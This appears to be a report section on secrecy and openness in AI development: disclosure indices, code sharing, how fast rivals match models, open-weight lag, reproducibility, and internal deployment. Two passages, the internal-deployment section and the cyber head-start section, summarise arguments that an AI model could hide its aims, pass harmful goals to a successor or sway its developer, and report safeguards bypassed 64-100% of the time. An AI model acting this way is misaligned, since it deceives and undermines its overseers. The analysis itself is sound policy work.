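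What companies disclose also suggests that safety is seldom their main reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Good test scores help to sell a model, while evidence of risks could help someone sue the company. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Eight companies disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, even though secrecy there would be easier to defend.

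Some companies withhold much less. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and published its estimate that one Granite model had cost $10 million to build. It sells AI mainly to other businesses, which may want to know where a model's data came from before they rely on it. A company can therefore disclose this much and stay in business, but IBM's model was small, and a company with a more valuable lead would give up more by doing the same.

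### Missing facts about the largest models

The Transparency Index covers only 13 companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on Epoch AI's wider list of models notable for reasons such as performance or citation count. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size.

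OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, amount of training data and training time for some of their largest models. As a result, published figures can make it look as if models have stopped growing. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the companies most likely to have built larger models no longer report their size. Researchers can still estimate the computing power used in training, and those estimates have continued to rise.

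Developers still release some models openly. In 2025, they released 45 of the 95 notable models in Epoch AI's data by letting customers' programs use them over the internet, which was the most common method. The next most common was publishing the weights without restrictions. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so these figures describe prominent models, not everything AI developers produce.

### Where the company papers went

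Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models by themselves in 2025, and universities produced one. But Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that, at ten conferences, the share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of its data. Stanford HAI counted 19 company papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six among those of 2024, although the 2024 list may change as citations accumulate.

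Companies could have published more papers than before and still lost share to universities, because the five conferences that Coakley's team studied published twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2020.

Some company research has probably moved to places without peer review. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies increasingly post their work on their own websites or on preprint servers, and cite Meta's report on its first LLaMA model and OpenAI's on GPT-4. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) looked at more than 9,000 papers with public code. Only 4.7% of those written entirely by company researchers had gone from preprint to full publication, compared with 23.2% of those from universities and other public bodies. Both figures are surprisingly low, perhaps because the database missed some conference papers, so the difference between them is more informative than either number.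 These researchers had all shared their code, so a company can stop publishing at conferences without becoming secretive.

Still, companies may have stopped submitting the papers they least want to share. University papers usually documented their methods better than company papers until 2017, but since 2018 company papers have more often been the better documented. Coakley and colleagues suggest this may be because companies now send conferences mostly academic-style work whose code no longer gives them an advantage. DeepMind's reported embargo on "strategic" papers would have the same effect.

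This kind of selection can make a conference look more open even though nobody is sharing more than before. Suppose 60 of 100 papers come with code, and companies then stop submitting ten of the 40 that don't. The proportion with code rises from 60% to 67%.

But missing company papers can account for only a small part of the increase, so most of it must come from authors sharing code more often. If conferences had lost ten papers without code for every 100 they published in 2024, adding those papers back would lower the share with code from 69% to 63%. For such losses alone to raise the share from 13% to 69%, the conferences would have had to shrink by about four fifths, but they grew tenfold.

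### Rules that ask for code and rules that ask about harm

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which asks authors whether they have provided things like code, data and hardware details. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has had an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

The checklists do not seem to have caused the increase in sharing, which began years earlier. Coakley and colleagues measured how fast seven practices were spreading at each conference before and after it introduced its checklist or statement. Of the 35 comparisons, only 15 showed faster growth afterwards, slightly fewer than expected by chance. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by about five percentage points a year both before and after.

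Hardware was the exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that described the computers used had been growing by less than one percentage point a year, and then grew by almost 12. Authors can satisfy this checklist item by adding a sentence, whereas cleaning up code for others to use takes days and may help a competitor. A checklist may work better for information that authors forget to include than for information they have a reason to withhold.

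The test has limits. Growth in code sharing has to slow once nearly everyone shares code, and ICML had used its checklist for only two of the years studied. Code sharing might also have slowed without the checklists, in which case they helped sustain it.

Conferences also ask about harm. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harmful effects, and let reviewers refer worrying papers to ethics reviewers. The following year it moved the question about harm into its checklist. It now uses the checklist to ask authors whether they have released their code and what safeguards they have put on models or data that people could easily misuse. Authors can satisfy both requests by publishing the code and limiting access to a dangerous model.

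Ethics review has rarely stopped a paper. In 2020 the organisers rejected four on ethical grounds, out of more than 9,000 submissions, and asked for changes to several others. The number of rejections may understate the effect, because some authors will have removed a dataset or added a safeguard before submitting. However, researchers usually write an impact statement at the end of a project, when it is too late to choose a different project.

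Coakley and colleagues think authors who can't share their code or data should have to say why. In 2024, 27% of papers used open data but offered no code. If conferences published the authors' reasons, the result would be the first large count of how often AI researchers hold something back to prevent harm. Some authors would give the most flattering reason, but reviewers could ask them to justify it.

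Governments can require disclosure from companies that ignore conferences. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expected that, from 2026 onwards, this would raise scores on training data, one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

### Changed norms or different leaders?

Norms on openness have changed in both directions. Conference authors came to treat sharing code as normal before any checklist included it. Some leading companies became less open, as OpenAI did when it published the size of GPT-2 but not of GPT-4. Because these companies changed their own practices, a shift in who does the research can't explain the change.

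A field can become less open even if no group within it does. As an invented example, suppose universities release the training code for half of their models and companies for a tenth of theirs. If companies go from building half of the leading models to building 90%, and universities build the rest, the share released with training code falls from 30% to 14%. Companies do build a growing share of leading models, and universities can't easily reverse this because they lack the computing power to train the largest ones.

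University researchers may also pick up company habits when the two work together. Houssard found that 14.3% of papers by mixed teams went on to full publication, a rate between those of universities and companies. Mixed teams also chose topics much like those of companies. Papers without a company author, about four fifths of the sample, were still clearly different from those with one. This suggests that universities have kept their own norms, although the study compared groups rather than following them over time.

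The published figures don't show how much of the decline in openness comes from companies changing their behavior and how much from companies taking over the leading work. Epoch AI's data could help answer this, since they record who built each notable model and whether its training code is public. Researchers could calculate each year's release rate separately for companies and universities, then work out what the overall rate would have been if the mix of developers had stayed the same.

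## Does withholding AI work slow its spread, and what does it cost?

Most leading AI models now come from companies that disclose little about how they made them. If a company keeps its methods secret to prevent harm, the secrecy has to delay other developers long enough for people to prepare, and the delay has to be worth what outsiders lose while they wait.

Measuring how much secrecy delays others would require comparing how long they take to catch up when a developer publishes a method with how long they take when it keeps the same method secret. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because rivals can't unlearn what they have read. Gross could compare thousands of wartime inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time, but AI has only a few large cases, and in each one the developer itself decided what to withhold.

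Researchers therefore rely on case studies. They record when other developers matched a model, find out what slowed them down, and estimate when they would have matched it under a different policy. The dates are fairly reliable, although a developer may have matched the model earlier without announcing it. The estimates are educated guesses.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published a paper on its text generator GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights or training code. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces how the capability spread to other developers. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta took 23 months to offer an equally good model, OPT-175B, to researchers, who had to apply for the weights.

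Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but had not known how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably models improved as they got larger. Other developers mainly lacked computing power, followed by people who knew how to train very large models. He estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, which was cheaper partly because chips had improved. OpenAI had already published much of the method, so most of the 23 months reflects the cost and difficulty of training.

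Cottier also estimated how much particular kinds of openness and secrecy had mattered:

| What happened | Who it affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others learned that GPT-3 existed | DeepMind and Google | Six months faster | 1 to 18 months |
| OpenAI published GPT-3's training settings | EleutherAI | Two weeks faster | 0 to 6 weeks |
| OpenAI withheld its training code | EleutherAI | Two months slower | 1 to 6 months |
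| OpenAI withheld its training code | Meta | Two weeks slower | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets, and code to prepare them, were hard to get | EleutherAI | Four weeks slower | 1 to 10 weeks |

If knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, DeepMind would have needed 13 months without that knowledge, rather than seven. The interval around the six-month estimate is wide, so the 13 months could be anywhere from eight to 25. Cottier couldn't tell whether the speed-up came from the paper, the excitement when people tried the model, or inside knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had begun work on larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push.

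Secrecy gains more time when nobody else is close to the same discovery, so Cottier also estimated how early GPT-3 was. Based on the average trend in computing power, a model of its size would have been expected in June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. Allowing for unusually expensive projects moved the date to July 2020, two months after the paper. A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed competitors forward by about a year, which suggested May 2021. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, for an average of about 11 months. Because the estimates differ by almost two years, the result depends heavily on the weights.

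OpenAI and DeepMind had also delayed their papers, by about four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher, partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed diffusion significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. His account of what rivals lacked suggests that each month of delay mattered more for GPT-3, because its paper showed them that larger models were worth building, which they already knew by the time DeepMind finished Gopher. Even if OpenAI had never published, he expected another developer to make the same discovery within about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

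Withholding a model can also prompt others to build an open one. Meta justified OPT-175B partly by arguing that restricted access had kept researchers from studying how large language models work, and the group behind BLOOM gave a similar reason. The students who copied GPT-2 had also objected to OpenAI's caution. A developer that wants to slow a model's spread may do better by giving careful researchers enough access that they have less reason to copy it.

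Once someone releases a model's weights, most of the cost barrier disappears. Cottier estimated that computing for even the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost only about 20% as much as computing for its development. Producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages. Many organisations that could not have trained GPT-3 could afford that.

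### Learning that something works, and learning how

A developer can help its rivals just by announcing a result. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor that reasoning. Competitors learned that the approach worked but had to work out the method themselves.

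The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, it released the finished model, R1, with open weights and a paper on the method. DeepSeek had trained a model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the training made it more likely to produce answers that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek had published this way of comparing answers in early 2024, so it already had a central part of the method when OpenAI showed how much such training could achieve.

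Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after the first proprietary model with a similar score, which is exactly the time between the o1 preview and R1. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning examples from those models. If OpenAI was right, selling access to its products had also helped a competitor.

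OpenAI's announcement had mostly helped organisations that could work out a method themselves, but DeepSeek's paper also helped those that couldn't, including people with far fewer resources. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the paper's approach to train a small model to solve an arithmetic game, spending about $30 on computing.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs explained much more about AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins combine with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Their paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 with detailed pseudocode but no working code or weights. Scientists could use the model through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial use. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said the companies had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's drug-discovery business. Hundreds of scientists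 protested, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November and let academics apply for the weights.

By then, other developers had used the published description to build similar models. Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released theirs by September, and on 17 November researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could also use. Withholding the code and weights gave DeepMind and Isomorphic a lead of about four months over well-equipped teams, and the pseudocode had saved those teams much of the work.

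An open equivalent of o1 arrived after about four months, compared with 23 for GPT-3, even though OpenAI revealed much less about o1. In these cases, the lag seems to have depended more on how close rivals already were and how much training cost than on how much the developer withheld. But these are famous results that many people wanted to copy. An obscure training method might stay secret for years without outsiders knowing it existed.

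### How far behind are open-weight models?

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models cover many more releases than these case studies do. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day every day after that. The lag on a given date therefore depends partly on how recently someone released a good open model.

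Epoch AI reduced this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. When it counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better, the average lag was four months. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average was six months. By the more lenient test, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

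The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, which would make these models look closer to the frontier than they are.

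In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The Chinese company Z.ai then released a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two studies used different tests, so they don't show whether the lag was growing again.

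Secrecy may explain only part of each of these lags, because a developer with fewer chips or less money would trail the leaders even if the leaders published everything. If a developer is six months behind and four of those months come from having less computing power, publishing every method would reduce the lag to four months at best. If computing power accounted for only one month, publication might reduce the lag to one month. Benchmark scores would be the same in both cases, so they can't show how much of the lag comes from secrecy.

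Closed companies also reveal information about their models by selling access to them. Buyers can study a model's answers and perhaps train another model on them. If companies kept their best models entirely internal, competitors might fall further behind. Closed companies also read what open developers publish, including R1's method, and can use it to stay ahead.

Comparing public release dates also understates the lead. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, Anthropic began using a version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, 105 days before it released Fable 5. Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5, the first closed model to reach Ergo's score. If the internal version of Mythos was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about 280 days, or nine months, behind.

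### Taking work back

Researchers who regret a release can try to withdraw it. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million web photographs of 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, surveillance video of people walking across its campus. Critics had objected that the people in the datasets never agreed to be included, and that others could use the data to develop surveillance systems.

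Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers connected with these two datasets and a third in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They found that researchers had kept using the withdrawn data. Copies of the data and models trained on the images were still available, and other people had made new datasets from the old ones, often under new names. The creators had not said clearly enough that nobody should use the data any more, so a newcomer could easily miss the warning. The withdrawals may still have discouraged some researchers, but the study could not show how many would otherwise have used the data.

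A company can withdraw a hosted model much more effectively than one that customers have copies of. Anthropic withdrew two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

### What researchers cannot check

Secrecy about a model makes it harder to check claims about it. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, said he had asked for the code and never received it. Readers usually assume that a paper's reviewers could examine whatever they needed.

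Scientists in many fields also use commercial language models as research tools. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) worked out which conclusions a closed model can support. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text but hides everything in between.

| What the researcher wants to show | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
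|---|---|---|
| Some AI system can do a certain task | Yes | Yes |
| An answer is correct, when others can check it | Yes | Yes |
| A model performs well, or better than another | Only if its developer removes several obstacles | Yes |
| Something about its design explains its behaviour | Only if its developer removes even more obstacles | Yes, for explanations based on outputs |
| A particular process inside the model causes the behaviour | No | Sometimes, but the researcher may also need the training data or code |

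OpenAI's mathematical proofs belong in the second row because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who produced it. Checking claims about why the model can find proofs requires much more access.

One obstacle is that companies change their models. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. The test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime", which made it look as if it had got much worse at mathematics. Both GPT-3.5 versions in the comparison are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

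Commercial chatbots are also hard to study because they contain more than a language model. They may include a calculator, web search, filters and hidden instructions from the company. If a chatbot does well in arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the language model or the calculator produced the answers. Closed systems can also withhold information that a study needs. A doctor considering a chatbot for diagnosis would want to know how confident it is, but most methods of estimating this need the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which a fully closed system doesn't provide. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem, since it cannot read its own probabilities.

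Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let researchers choose an exact model version and promise to keep it available for a reasonable time. This would keep the weights secret but make many studies repeatable. They knew of no company that offered both with assurances researchers could trust.

Researchers can also lack information about open-weight models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A researcher can run such a model indefinitely and examine its internals, but may not be able to trace a bias or an ability back to the training data.

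### The gap between internal and public models

A company that delays a release usually keeps using the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that employees could misuse such a model, or that it could act against its developer's intentions. Even an unused model could do harm if someone stole its weights. Developers who test a model only just before release may already have been running these risks for months, so METR wants them to forecast and test for dangerous abilities earlier. It also favours much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

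*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release can make things worse. Its author worries that a model able to automate AI research could, if it had harmful aims, pass them on to the next model while only the company is using it. By the time the company tests the more capable successor for release, that model may be able to hide its aims or influence the decision. Delaying the release also leaves the public and most governments with an outdated idea of what AI can do, and it concentrates the best systems in a few hands. The author recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

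This argument depends on what the delay is for. The author accepts that keeping a model from the public can reduce misuse in the short term, but judges the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos to be low. Rivals could also use a released model to speed up their own research or train on its answers. The author considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it, though nobody has measured the size of these effects. The argument is strongest for models that speed up AI research, because a company gains most from using those privately.

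If a company gave selected outsiders access to its models, they could report what the models can do, which would reduce some of these drawbacks. In a footnote, the author suggests that companies should release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that. Amodei's planned experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model in research also addresses internal use, but wouldn't by itself let outsiders see the model any sooner.

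### Can a few months be enough?

People who favour restricted access can argue that a short delay is worthwhile even if others will catch up. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to repair software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) make this case for Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start before attackers had access to similarly capable models.

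Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking as the first version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have trained the model in response, so Anthropic's secrecy did not stop it from reaching a similar level. But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could monitor its users. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 with open weights in August mattered more for defenders. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from making a competitor look careless and its own restraint look useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

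By that reckoning, the head start lasted about four months. It could easily have been longer, since Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether later open-weight models would match that jump. Lags measured during steady progress don't reliably predict how long a sudden lead will last.

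Whether four months is enough depends on how long a repair takes. If defenders can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix within four months, even a small permanent lead protects them against each new generation of models. If installing the fix takes six months, attackers will have time to use many of the flaws first. Patching was already a bottleneck for the Glasswing partners, and publishing a fix can even help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed this with GLM-5.3 and fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users.

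Restricted access can also hold back the people it is meant to help. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders were denied Mythos just as attackers gained a nearly comparable open-weight model that nobody could monitor. The objection is strongest for defenders outside the chosen group, who had to protect their systems with weaker tools. Anthropic later let security professionals apply for access, which answers the objection only for those who qualify.

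A short delay is harder to justify for a general training method, because there is no particular flaw to repair. Keeping such a method secret for four months improves safety only if somebody uses those months to make the next models safer, or if the developer slows down.
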